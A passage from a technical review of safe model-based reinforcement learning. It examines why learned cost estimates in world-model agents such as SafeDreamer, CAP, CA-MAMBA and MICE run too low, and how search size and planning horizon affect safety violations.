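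Lowering the budget brought measured cost closer to zero on both PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, and tended to reduce reward on PointGoal1. The experiment doesn't change the cost model's design, though a safer policy also collects different training data. The result is some evidence against severe underestimation. If imagined cost had stayed below every budget throughout training, the multiplier would have gone to zero at every setting, and changing the budget would have had no effect. The scale of the estimates can't be inferred from this result, because BSRP-Lag adds up 15 overlapping forecasts before comparing the total with the budget.

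A larger stochastic latent state led to a bigger drop in cost on PointGoal2. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that perception affects how well the cost model predicts. But the ablation changes the whole agent, because every other part uses the same latent state. A larger one could also improve the predicted motion of the robot, the cost critic or the policy.

Removing the loss for reconstructing camera images made reward rise more slowly on PointGoal1 and kept cost from falling. Huang and colleagues suggest that better reconstruction goes with more accurate cost predictions, but they didn't measure the cost model's accuracy in this ablation. Removing the loss also affects the whole agent, because the images supply most of the information that shapes the latent state.

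Cost probably suffered more than reward because violations are rare. The robot receives some reward for progress at nearly every step, so the latent state can come to encode the goal's location from reward alone. Violations give a much weaker signal about where the hazards are. If the latent state doesn't record hazards, the cost model can at best predict the same average risk everywhere, which gives the policy no way to reduce cost. The failure therefore suggests that the cost model can't tell safe actions from dangerous ones, whether or not it also underestimates cost.

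Huang and colleagues came closest to isolating the cost model by changing only the weight on unsafe steps in its loss. They found that a higher weight may help reduce cost. They saw similar results over one million steps on PointGoal1 and two million on PointGoal2, and recommend tuning the weight for each environment. They think a higher weight speeds up the cost model's learning by offsetting the scarcity of violations.

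There is a less flattering explanation. If the true probability of a violation is $p$ and unsafe steps count $w$ times as much as safe ones, a fully trained classifier outputs

$$\hat p=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

A weight of 10 turns a risk of 0.2% into an estimate of 2%, and a risk of 50% into an estimate of 91%. Small risks grow almost tenfold, so in mostly safe states a budget of 2 would act roughly like a budget of 0.2. Huang and colleagues had already found that a lower budget reduces cost, so the weight may work by inflating the estimate rather than correcting an error in it. Comparing a high weight with an equivalent cut in the budget would distinguish the two explanations, though imperfectly, because the cost loss also helps to train the latent state.

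### CAP and adjustable inflation

CAP, short for conservative and adaptive penalty, inflates predicted cost on purpose. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It replaces the cost $c$ of each step with

$$c+\kappa\,u$$

where $u$ measures the world model's uncertainty at that step and $\kappa$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. They prove that if the added amount is large enough to cover the effect of the model's errors, any policy that meets the budget under inflated cost also meets it in the real environment.

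For environments with finitely many states and actions, they give a value of $u$ that guarantees this with probability $1-\delta$:

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8n}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}}$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $n$ is how often the agent has tried the action in that state. The guarantee requires a large $u$. In Ma and colleagues' test, a grid of 64 cells with four actions, the agent collects 15,000 samples, an average of about 59 per state and action. With $\delta=0.05$, $u$ would still be about 1.16 at the end of training, although the error it bounds can never exceed 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty can be so large that no policy meets the budget.

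In practice, CAP therefore tunes $\kappa$ from the measured cost $C_k$ of each episode, with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\kappa\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(C_k-d)\big)$$

This update has the same form as Safe SLAC's multiplier update, but it acts on a different part of the agent. A multiplier increases the penalty for every predicted violation, so it has no effect on a hazard whose predicted cost is zero. Raising $\kappa$ adds cost wherever the world model is uncertain, even where the cost model predicts none, but it doesn't help when the world model is wrong and its uncertainty is low.

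The grid experiment isolates the learned transitions better than any camera task does. The algorithm knows the cost function, and an exact solver finds the best policy that stays within a limit of 0.1 in the learned model, so no error can come from a cost model, critic or multiplier. With no inflation, an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies in each run broke the limit in the real environment. Provided the solver found policies that met the limit in the model, the model underestimated the cost of each one that broke it in the real environment.

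If the model's errors were symmetric, a policy that sits exactly at the limit in the model would break it about half the time in reality, so violations alone don't show that the model is too optimistic on average. The average final cost without inflation was 0.0965, slightly below the limit. With adaptive inflation, Ma and colleagues counted no violations in 100 runs, although they acknowledge in an appendix that the first policy may break the limit.

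The image-based test was Car-Racing, in which a car drives around a randomly generated track. The agent sees the track from above at 64 by 64 pixels. It incurs a cost of 1 on any step when a wheel skids, and the cost budget is zero. CAP uses a recurrent latent world model and the same type of constrained planner as SafeDreamer's OSRP. It measures uncertainty as the disagreement among five networks that predict the next latent state. Ma and colleagues trained each version for 200 episodes and averaged return and cost over the last ten.

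| Version | Return | Cost per episode | Episodes over budget during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without a cost constraint | 40.3 | 202.1 | 194.3 |
| $\kappa=0$ | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184.0 |
| $\kappa=0.1$ | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149.0 |
| $\kappa=1$ | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
| $\kappa=10$ | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 |
| Adaptive $\kappa$ | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |

Even without inflation, the constraint cut cost by 95%, so the learned predictions were informative. The remaining cost of 9.3 is harder to dismiss than most overshoots, because this planner has no multiplier that could be too slow and a budget of zero doesn't depend on the units. Either the planner chose plans with a predicted cost of zero that then led to skids, or it found too few such plans and chose those with the lowest predicted cost.

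One possible reason is that, when costs are binary, CAP counts a step as a violation only if the classifier's output, plus any inflation, crosses a threshold. Without inflation, the threshold is a probability of 50%, so CAP would assign zero cost to a plan with a 40% risk of skidding on each of its 12 steps, although the plan's expected cost is 4.8. This rounding makes a budget of zero workable, because safe steps don't add small positive costs as they do in SafeDreamer, but it also causes underestimation that more accurate probabilities wouldn't fix. The short plan may also contribute, because a car may already be going too fast for a bend that lies beyond the twelfth step.

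Changing $\kappa$ alters only the cost the planner uses, not the architecture, so it is a narrower change than SafeDreamer's latent-size or reconstruction ablations. It doesn't identify which error the inflation corrects. At $\kappa=0.1$, cost fell and return rose, so the benefit there didn't come only from more cautious behavior. At $\kappa=10$, the car earned almost no reward, yet more episodes went over budget than at $\kappa=1$. If inflation pushes nearly every step over the threshold, all plans have the same predicted cost, and the planner can't pick the safer ones.

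An agent can also reach a low cost on this task without inflation. Huang and colleagues ran BSRP-Lag on Car-Racing with a similar cost function and no penalty for model uncertainty, and it ended at 0.04 skids per episode. The two agents differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains this result.

### Learned and fixed prices on cost

Shmueli and Shperberg ran the most systematic test of the multiplier, using CA-MAMBA, their agent for teams. They changed only the multiplier and kept the design of the world model and the policy update the same. A multiplier of 1 gives cost and reward equal weight after the agent has standardised both.

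The experiments used two tasks. The discrete task is a StarCraft battle called 8m, in which eight soldiers fight eight opponents. The cost is the number of soldiers lost, and the limit is zero. If time runs out with enemies alive, surviving soldiers generally count as lost too. In the continuous task, HalfCheetah, two agents control a two-legged robot that incurs cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. Each table entry is the average of three runs, and when a cell has two entries, they come from separate sets of runs.

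| Price on cost | 8m: soldiers lost | 8m: battles won | HalfCheetah: cost, limit 5 | HalfCheetah: cost, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 63% | 474 | 400 |
| Learned from imagined cost | 2.49 | 95% | 29.1 | 87.0 |
| Learned from measured cost | 2.05 | 95% | 18.2 | 16.6 |
| The same, starting at 1 | – | – | 4.0 | 19.1 |
| PID controller on measured cost | 8.00 | 0% | 6.1 | 25.3 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% | 0.6, 2.4 | 2.7, 1.2 |
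| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% | – | – |

With a cost limit of 5 on HalfCheetah, agents that learned their penalty weight from measured cost ended at a cost of 18.2, while agents with a fixed weight of 1 met the limit in all six runs and earned about the same reward. The fixed-weight agents used the same kind of learned cost estimates, so those estimates were good enough to meet the limit, and the other agents exceeded it because their learned weight was too low.

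CA-MAMBA adds $4\times10^{-5}$ to its cost multiplier for each unit of cost above the limit. Over about 1,000 training episodes, a multiplier that starts near zero can reach 1 only if cost exceeds the limit by an average of 25 per episode, which means an average cost of 30 with a limit of 5. Starting the multiplier at 1 and keeping the update rule brought the average cost down to 4.0, although one of the three runs still exceeded the limit. Making the updates ten times larger also met the limit, at an average cost of 4.6, but with 25% less reward. Similarly, tripling the multiplier's learning rate had made Safe SLAC safer on DoggoGoal1.

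A higher penalty weight isn't always safer. On 8m, with a fixed weight of 5, the soldiers learned to avoid combat until time ran out, and all eight were lost in every episode as a result. The PID controller failed in the same way because it raised the weight above 8 before the agents had learned to fight. Someone looking only at the cost curve might blame the cost model for either failure.

The rows for imagined and measured cost show the results of the same swap that Hogewind and colleagues made, this time with numbers. On 8m, the weight on cost reached 0.22 with imagined cost and 0.54 with measured cost. CA-MAMBA's imagined cost was about a third too low, which would account for a drop from 0.54 to roughly 0.36. The rest of the drop may come from discounting, or from rollouts that start after some soldiers have already died. The difference in final losses, 2.49 against 2.05, is about the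 size of the variation between runs.

HalfCheetah shows a larger gap at a limit of 25, where the agent's cost is 87.0 when it uses imagined cost and 16.6 when it uses measured cost, but a mismatch in units may again be responsible. With CA-MAMBA's discount of 0.99, a perfect forecast of discounted cost for a policy exactly at this limit is about $0.025/0.01=2.5$. Shmueli and Shperberg describe no conversion between the two scales, and without one the penalty weight on cost would start to fall long before the robot met the limit.

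These experiments don't show that CA-MAMBA's cost estimates were accurate, since standardising hides any uniform error in scale. They also don't establish a general method, since a fixed penalty weight doesn't adjust to the cost limit. At a limit of 25, a weight of 1 left most of the allowed cost unused and reduced reward by 10% in one set of runs and 25% in the other. Shmueli and Shperberg tested fixed weights on only these two tasks, and no rule met the limit of zero on 8m. The HalfCheetah results for the weight learned from measured cost come from an earlier set of runs than the rest.

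## Direct comparisons of estimated cost with measured cost

Checking a cost critic is simple in a simulator. Researchers freeze the policy, run it for many episodes, average the discounted cost and subtract that average from the critic's output. The learning curves published for Safe SLAC and LAMBDA, in the original papers and in later re-runs, don't include this check. Most available checks are of agents that have no world model, read the robot's sensors rather than camera images, and train their critics on real experience.

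These results from SAC-Lagrangian, which has no world model, apply only partly to latent world-model agents. Safe SLAC's cost critic works the same way except that its input is a latent state, so selection and bootstrapping should lower its estimates similarly. LAMBDA and the background-planning variant of SafeDreamer train their critics on imagined costs, which adds world-model errors that can't be detected by testing SAC-Lagrangian. The size of a bias also depends on the task, the discount and the training schedule, so its size in one setting is a poor guide to its size in another.

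### Critics trained on real experience

SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that reuses stored experience. On two tasks, Wu and colleagues repeatedly ran the current policy for 100 episodes during training and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The estimate was too low, and the agent exceeded its cost limit. They call the underestimation severe but show it only as a curve, without numerical values.

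Both quantities are discounted, so a difference in units can't explain the gap. The paper doesn't specify which states the critic's average covers, but including states from later in an episode would probably raise the estimate.

SAC-Lagrangian also adjusts its multiplier using the critic's estimate, a method that Hogewind and colleagues abandoned in Safe SLAC. Given the measurement by Wu and colleagues, the bias that Hogewind and colleagues reported is more likely to be underestimation than overestimation. However, Wu and colleagues measured an agent that reads sensors, so their result doesn't show what a camera's limited view adds to the bias.

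An agent can underestimate cost even without reusing data from outdated policies. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested CPO and PID Lagrangian, two agents that collect fresh data for each policy update. They computed true values from 1,000 episodes of the current policy and found that both agents consistently underestimated cost in several environments. They attribute this to selection, which is plausible, but their measurement doesn't isolate the effect of selection. They also normalise costs during training and don't describe converting the critic's output back, so part of the gap could in principle come from mismatched units. Like Wu and colleagues, they report the gap only as a curve.

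*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, another agent that reuses stored experience, and measures its critics' bias on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with ten seeds each. The critics underestimated cost early in training, when the agent also exceeded its limit, and the bias then converged to zero. Almost any critic whose outputs start near zero will underestimate cost at first, so the early bias is weak evidence of selection. The paper describes the other agents in the comparison as either unstable or over-conservative, and over-conservative behavior suggests overestimated cost.

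Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, underestimation is a bigger obstacle than exploration. Changing how the agent explored made little difference on the navigation tasks, which supports this conclusion. The timing of the early violations is weaker evidence, because an untrained policy would run into hazards even with a perfect critic.

Their experiments also avoid a problem that complicates the interpretation of Safe SLAC and LAMBDA. All the agents that reuse stored experience convert the episode budget $d$ into the critic's discounted units:

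$$d_Q=d\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of decisions in an episode. The same conversion that gave 9.2 for Safe SLAC turns a budget of 10 over 400 decisions into 1.0 at a discount of 0.975. This discount gives an effective horizon of 40 decisions, compared with 200 for Safe SLAC, so cost is easier for COX-Q's critics to estimate.

### Raising the estimate

To counter underestimation, Wu and colleagues trained several cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights, and replaced the single estimate with an upper confidence bound:

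$$Q^c_{\text{UCB}}=\bar Q^c+k\,\sigma$$

$\bar Q^c$ is the critics' average estimate, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between them and $k$ sets the amount of pessimism. The Safety Gym experiments use six critics, with $k=0.5$ on most tasks. If the six estimates are 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. The bound, $\bar Q^c + k\sigma$, is then 10.6 with $k=0.5$ and 12.6 with $k=2$. If the true value is 15, both bounds are too low.

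With $k=2$, the bound was approximately an upper limit on the true cost in the two tasks where SAC-Lagrangian had underestimated it. But in a separate test on PointButton2, the bound did not overestimate cost early in training. The reported explanation is that costs are sparse, which makes the critics harder to train. Like LAMBDA's five models, critics that learn from the same few violations can produce similar estimates that are all too low.

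Setting $k=0$ keeps all the critics and removes only the margin. Violations rose significantly, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 the agent never settled on a policy that met its limit. This test isolates the effect of pessimism better than the greedy version of LAMBDA does, because the reward estimate stayed the same. Larger values of $k$ generally lowered cost, but values that were too large also limited reward.

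The complete agent, CAL, combines the bound with an augmented Lagrangian, which reduces the policy's oscillation around the cost limit. The policy then stays longer in familiar situations, where the critics have enough data for their estimates to agree. In the tests, the disagreement between critics shrank towards zero and the overestimated cost moved towards the true value.

CAL performs 20 updates per environment step on most tasks. When Wu and colleagues gave three competing agents more updates on PointButton2 and on a locomotion task, reward improved but safety didn't. Slow critic learning is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of those agents' violations. Li and colleagues report that frequent updates quickly made CAL over-conservative when costs were 0 or 1, and they cut the number to one per step.

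Gao and colleagues raise the estimate near known hazards instead of wherever critics disagree. Their method, MICE, stores states in which the most recent policy incurred a cost and adds a surcharge to similar states. Before normalisation, the surcharge is

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest stored state, measured after a random projection has compressed both states. If all ten neighbours are at distance 0, the surcharge is about 3.2. It falls to 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 and to 0.10 at a distance of 1. MICE therefore penalises a narrow zone around past violations and offers little protection against a new kind of hazard.

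MICE scales the added cost by a weight $\beta$. It compares the critic's estimate with the discounted cost of sampled episodes, then raises $\beta$ if the estimate is too low and reduces it if too high. MICE thus uses measured cost to correct the critic itself, whereas Safe SLAC uses it to correct only the weight on the critic's estimate.

The formula for $\beta$ also multiplies it by $\gamma^n$ at the $n$-th update. Taken literally, with a discount of 0.99 and no new corrections, this would shrink $\beta$ to about 1% of its starting value within 30 updates. This shrinkage supports a proof that the critic converges to the correct values, but the proof assumes a finite environment and a critic that stores a separate value for every state and action, so it doesn't cover the neural networks whose errors cause the problem. Another theorem limits how far one policy update can exceed the budget.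 With the published settings, that limit is too loose to be useful because it includes a term about 1,400 times the largest expected cost advantage in any state.

In experiments, the measured bias in MICE's cost estimates approached zero. MICE reduced violations on four navigation tasks while earning similar or higher reward than the comparison agents, and it stayed within the cost limit throughout training on four locomotion tasks. Gao and colleagues describe the plotted cost as discounted and mark the limit at 25. With a discount of 0.99, that limit would correspond to about 250 violations in 1,000 steps, so the plotted cost is probably not discounted.

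Two further tests help explain the improvement. Using the higher estimate of two critics reduced underestimation on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 but didn't remove it, which fits with Hogewind and colleagues' failure to repair Safe SLAC's critic using related techniques. Replacing the surcharge with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3. So it matters where the estimate rises, and a uniform increase works less well than the surcharge.

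COX-Q has five cost critics, each of which predicts quantiles of future cost instead of a single average. It pools and sorts these predictions and can discard the lowest ones, which raises the estimate. Li and colleagues switched this truncation off on the navigation tasks because it can suppress learning when rewards and costs are sparse. The bias converged to zero on those tasks, so that result isn't evidence that truncation works. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the pooled quantiles.

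Training the navigation agents still involved some pessimism about cost, because the policy and multiplier used an upper estimate based on the top half of the predicted quantiles. The paper doesn't specify whether the plotted bias is for this upper estimate or for the average. If it is for the upper estimate, a bias of zero would mean that the average prediction was still too low.

### Imagined cost against real cost

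Shmueli and Shperberg compared imagined cost with real cost in 18 runs of CA-MAMBA, which has a latent world model. They averaged each cost per step over the last tenth of training, then scaled both averages to a discounted window of 14 steps, the length over which CA-MAMBA imagines costs. Imagined cost was lower than real cost in 17 of the 18 runs, and the remaining run had almost no real cost.

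The table shows results for runs that learned their multiplier from measured cost, with three runs per task. The gap implied by the two biases comes from the exact formula given earlier. The figure for 8m is calculated from the published averages.

| | 8m, limit 0 | HalfCheetah, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined cost over 14 steps | 0.728 | 0.037 |
| Real cost over 14 steps | 1.083 | 0.056 |
| Measured gap | 0.35 | 0.020 |
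| Gap as a share of real cost | 33% | 35% |
| Cost-prediction bias per step | 0.00034 | 0.00036 |
| Transition bias per step | 0.063 | −0.00023 |
| Gap implied by the two biases | 0.82 | 0.002 |

The gap on HalfCheetah averages 35% but varies widely across the three runs, at 68%, 23% and 4%. The average gap is about 1.5 violations per 1,000-step episode, which is small relative to a limit of 25 but would use up three quarters of SafeDreamer's limit of 2.

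The cost model was accurate on average. Its bias on stored data was below 1% of real cost on 8m and about 2% on HalfCheetah, although the HalfCheetah figure varied by 14 percentage points between runs. In separate logs from three robot tasks, its predictions rose and fell with real cost, with an average error of 0.001 to 0.004 per step. When the Ant robots incurred no cost, the model predicted almost none. A model can be accurate on average and still miss violations, and Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge that they haven't measured how often theirs predicts the steps on which soldiers die.

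On 8m, the transition bias has the right sign to explain the gap, because the world model predicted next states with less future cost than the real ones. But the two biases together imply a gap more than twice the measured one on 8m and only a tenth of it on HalfCheetah. The transition figures rely on the cost critic, whose forecast extends beyond 14 steps, and on stored states instead of states from a real rollout. The mismatch therefore doesn't contradict the formula, but it leaves the HalfCheetah gap unexplained.

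The method of comparison may also account for part of the 8m gap. A battle lasts only about 33 steps. If rollouts start at evenly spread points in a battle and the average includes imagined steps after the battle has ended, about a fifth of the imagined steps would have no cost. This could produce more than half of the 33% shortfall, even with a perfect world model. HalfCheetah's episodes are long enough to make the effect negligible. On both tasks, rollouts also start from stored states, some of which come from older policies.

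Of the three agents, SafeDreamer is the most similar to CA-MAMBA. Both use a single recurrent world model without added pessimism, and their rollouts are about the same length. If SafeDreamer's cost estimates were a third too low, the safety test in OSRP would accept plans with a true cost of up to 3 under a budget of 2. The background-planning variant is better protected because it uses summed estimates. LAMBDA is designed to inflate its estimates, so CA-MAMBA's result doesn't show whether they are too low or too high. CA-MAMBA also uses numerical observations, which avoids some of the difficulty of detecting hazards through a camera.

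### Correcting safety values while the robot acts

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) studied a different estimate, the safety value of a latent state. It measures how close the robot would come to failure if it acted as safely as possible from then on, and a negative value means failure is unavoidable. A safety filter lets the robot follow its usual policy while the predicted next state has a value above a threshold, and otherwise switches to a learned safety policy. The value isn't a sum of costs, so its error can't be compared directly with the percentages above. But the filter learns the value from imagined rollouts, so a world model that predicts harmless outcomes for dangerous actions makes it too high, just as it makes imagined cost too low.

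In one experiment, a DreamerV3 world model was trained on images from 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car. A slippery patch was then added where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. With existing safety filters, the car hit an obstacle because the filters' safety estimates didn't adjust enough. One of these filters, UNISafe, treats a state as unsafe when an ensemble of predictors disagrees about it, but disagreement stayed low even on the slippery patch. Another, AcoFi, compares the safety value with its own training target, and the two can agree when both depend on the same faulty world model. LAMBDA may fail in the same way as UNISafe, because its pessimism also depends on disagreement.

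Cao and Bansal base their correction on errors that the robot can observe. At each step, the filter measures the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one it infers from the new image. Recent distances determine a radius $q$, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted state $\hat z_{t+1}$:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le q}V(z)$$

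The adaptive conformal inference algorithm enlarges $q$ after a prediction error exceeds it and otherwise lets it shrink. Calibration runs set an upper limit on $q$, and the filter starts at that limit, so it is most cautious while it has little data. In the car test, prediction error rose on the slippery patch, $q$ grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. In further tests in simulation and on a real robot, the paper reports significantly fewer failures than with existing filters, with no loss of task completion.

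The proven bound limits how often prediction errors exceed the radius, which is weaker than a bound on how often the robot fails. The correction works only if the world model's errors become visible before the danger does. In the car test, the slippery patch provided that warning. If the latent state leaves out a hazard, the predicted and inferred states can agree until the collision.

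## Tests of stronger planning and longer horizons

If learned cost estimates are too low partly because agents select behaviour with low estimates, stronger selection should widen the gap between estimated and actual cost. Selection becomes stronger when an agent samples more plans, refines them over more rounds, plans further ahead, or trains its policy for longer on imagined data. A clean test would vary one of these while keeping the world model fixed, and plot imagined cost against measured cost. No published study of a safe latent world-model agent appears to have done this. The closest experiments either record violations without predicted cost, or compare predictions with outcomes for quantities unrelated to safety.

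### More sampled plans

Sampling more plans should have only a small effect on cost underestimation. If plans have equal true costs and independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest of 512 estimates is on average about 3.0 standard deviations too low, and the lowest of 65,536 is about 4.3 too low. Sampling 128 times as many plans therefore increases the error by only about 40%, which a small experiment could easily miss.

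*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the ideal test. It studies planners that look for actions whose predicted outcome resembles a picture of the goal, so they minimise a distance to the goal rather than a safety cost. Jia and colleagues ran the chosen plans in a simulator, which let them compare the predicted distance with the real one.

They then quadrupled the number of sampled plans. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block across a plane, changes in predicted and real distance tended to go together, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.24 for two world models. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the larger search lowered the predicted distance on 108 of 112 tasks, but the correlations were −0.10 and −0.02, so plans with a lower predicted distance were generally no better in practice.

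On Metaworld, a known solution had a real distance of zero, but one of the world models predicted a distance of 0.58 for it, compared with an average of 0.32 for the planner's own choices. More search can't fix this, because the planner would reject the solution even if it sampled it. Jia and colleagues also used the model to choose from growing subsets of a fixed set of recorded action sequences. Larger subsets raised success from 47% to 63% on tasks where the model ranked the sequences most accurately, but lowered it from 42% to 32% where the rankings were least accurate.

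In another test, PushT and its planner stayed the same, but the world model's predictor ran at lower numerical precision. The share of one model's failures in which it rated a failing plan above the known solution rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits. This is good evidence that the harm from planning pressure depends on the model's accuracy, so an amount of search that is safe with one model can be risky with a less accurate one.

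It's less clear how far this applies to safety. Every plan has some distance to the goal, and these planners minimise it directly. SafeDreamer's planner instead mostly uses cost as a pass-or-fail test and then ranks plans by reward. Extra samples therefore matter for cost mainly when a high-reward plan passes close to a hazard.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested the effect of search size on PointGoal1 and PointGoal2. The world models learned from recorded data, and the planners acted in the simulator without further training. The robot used sensor readings instead of camera images, and each episode ended at the first violation. In place of a cost model, a network predicted the distance to the nearest violation, and the planners looked for paths that kept a chosen margin from every hazard.

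Two of the planners were sampling methods: the cross-entropy method and MPPI, a related method that gives better-scoring plans more weight. A third started from a small MPPI search and improved the result by successive convexification, which finds the exact best plan for each of a series of simplified problems. The table shows results on PointGoal1 with a planning horizon of 10 steps, averaged over margins from 0.1 to 0.5 metres.

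| Planner | Plans sampled per round | Episodes ending in a violation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 512 | 23% | 0.87 |
| MPPI | 65,536 | 24% | 1.15 |
| Cross-entropy | 512 | 18% | 0.98 |
| Cross-entropy | 65,536 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Convex planner, started from MPPI | 512 | 20% | 1.30 |

The cross-entropy planner's violation rate rose by 8 percentage points with the larger search. With 120 episodes per setting, a rough 95% interval for that increase runs from −2 to +18 points, so this is only weak evidence of a real increase. MPPI's rate barely changed. On PointGoal2, the larger search raised both planners' returns and had little effect on their violations.

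Violations that came without warning are a better sign of underestimation. Younger counted a violation as unwarned if every plan in the preceding steps, up to the length of the horizon, had kept its margin in the world model. The two sampling planners together had 11 such violations in 1,440 episodes with the small search and 20 in 1,440 with the large one. Selection predicts more of them with the larger search, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time even if search size made no difference.

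Violations also rarely came without warning. For each planner, 93% to 98% of them followed a plan that the world model had already marked as unsafe. In most cases, then, the model had predicted the danger but the planner hadn't found a safe alternative, although an earlier mistake may have put the robot in that position.

With equal computing time, 25% of the sampling planners' episodes ended in a violation, compared with 21% of the convex planner's. The convex planner's rate was 3.8 points lower than MPPI's (95% interval from 9.0 lower to 1.5 higher) and 3.3 points lower than the cross-entropy method's (8.4 lower to 1.7 higher). These figures come from one model per task. Across all six models with a 10-step horizon, the differences were only 0.1 points in the convex planner's favour and 0.7 points against it. The convex planner, though the stronger optimiser, therefore seems about as safe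 as heavy sampling.

The size of the margin mattered much more than the choice of planner. With no margin on PointGoal1, 57% of the convex planner's episodes ended in a violation, even though 97% of its plans satisfied the safety constraint in the model. A planner that maximises reward tends to choose paths along the edge of a hazard, where a tiny prediction error is enough to cause a violation. A margin of half a metre cut the violation rate to 7%. On the more crowded PointGoal2, the same margin raised the rate from 13% at smaller margins to 43%, apparently because few safe plans were left.

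### More rounds of search

Extra rounds concentrate the search around plans that already score well. Studies of goal-reaching planners mostly find that extra rounds help up to a point and then make no further difference. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026), a planner on PushT succeeded 96% of the time with either 8 or 30 rounds. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) kept the world models fixed and varied the rounds from 1 to 30. With an intermediate target on PushT, success rose from 3.1% after one round to 69.5% after ten, and was the same after thirty. With the distant final goal as the target, success never exceeded 2.3%.

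*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) suggests why late rounds can be harmless. A wider search raised the success rate of a single plan on PushT from 12.5% to 67.4%, but the plan with the best score then succeeded about as often as a random one from the final candidates. By that point, the candidates may be so similar that choosing the most overrated one does little harm.

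None of these experiments measured safety violations. For SafeDreamer, extra rounds could reduce measured cost, because its planner draws the final plan from a distribution without running the safety test on it. Extra rounds could narrow that distribution, making the final plan more like the ones that passed the test. They could also increase measured cost if they converge on a route whose cost the model misses. Huang and colleagues use six rounds and report no test of other values.

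### Longer horizons and the perfect simulator

A longer horizon increases planning pressure because it gives the planner more actions to adjust and lets prediction errors build up. It also lets the planner account for more hazards, so the planner can become safer even as its cost estimates get worse.

One control experiment by Huang and colleagues separates the effect of a short horizon from that of prediction error. They gave a planner the real simulator, and it struggled to stay safe on PointButton1. The planner sampled 150 plans per round for six rounds, looked 15 decisions ahead and had no critic.

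This planner had no world model, and its predicted costs for the next 15 decisions were correct by construction, so cost underestimation over that horizon cannot explain its violations. A plan can incur no cost for 15 decisions and still leave the robot heading for a collision on the sixteenth. The result is the clearest evidence that exceeding a cost budget doesn't by itself show that the cost estimate was wrong.

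Huang and colleagues' explanation, a short horizon and no cost critic, is plausible but probably incomplete. OSRP's safety test has both limitations, yet Huang and colleagues report that OSRP converged to nearly zero cost on the camera tasks, so something else must have kept its cost low.

One possible explanation is that OSRP samples 500 plans per round, while Huang and colleagues limited the simulator planner to 150 because simulating plans takes a lot of computation. If only 1% of random plans avoid a collision, a first round of 150 plans has a 22% chance of containing none of them, compared with 0.7% for 500. Another is that a learned cost model can output a small probability of a violation when the robot is merely close to a hazard, while the simulator's cost stays at zero until contact. A slightly imprecise cost model may therefore work like a safety margin. No experiment shows which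 explanation is correct.

*IMWM* (2026) reports a similar failure in a planner that aims for goal images. Even with the true dynamics in place of the learned ones, the planner couldn't find a successful plan within its search budget. More search would be the right remedy there, whereas on Metaworld more search mostly improved the predicted outcomes.

Younger compared horizons of 10, 20 and 30 steps on PointGoal1 and found that every planner was safer at longer horizons. At horizons of 20 and 30, the convex planner differed from each sampling planner by 3.3 percentage points, which is a single violation in the 30 episodes run per setting. Each horizon also used a separate world model trained on sequences of that length, so the improvement could come from the model instead of the planning.

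The same experiments compared each plan's predicted return with the discounted return the robot then received. Predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 at a horizon of 10, by 2.20 to 2.44 at 20 and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30, depending on the planner. These errors are in predicted return, not predicted cost. Younger expected the overestimates because the value network learns the return of the better actions in the data rather than the average.

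The convex planner's optimism was within the sampling planners' range at horizons of 10 and 20. At 30 it was 0.02 above that range, which could easily be chance. Younger found no evidence that the convex planner exploited the model more than sampling did. The increase with horizon is harder to interpret because the 10-step result pools six models and both tasks, while the 20-step and 30-step results each come from a single model trained on PointGoal1. Even if the increase is real, cost estimates may not follow the same pattern, since the distance network was trained differently from the value network.

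A longer horizon can also make danger look larger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) tested a safety critic that looks 1, 10, 25 or 50 steps ahead while noise and sudden pushes disturb a robot. The shortest horizon made the robot short-sighted, the longest could make it too cautious, and a horizon of 25 steps gave the most consistent results. The experiment changed the critic's horizon rather than the length of a search.

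### Trained policies and online planners

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, that a policy trained in imagination can retain biases from that experience even when it no longer consults the world model. An online planner, by contrast, searches before each action, then discards most of that search and starts again from a new observation.

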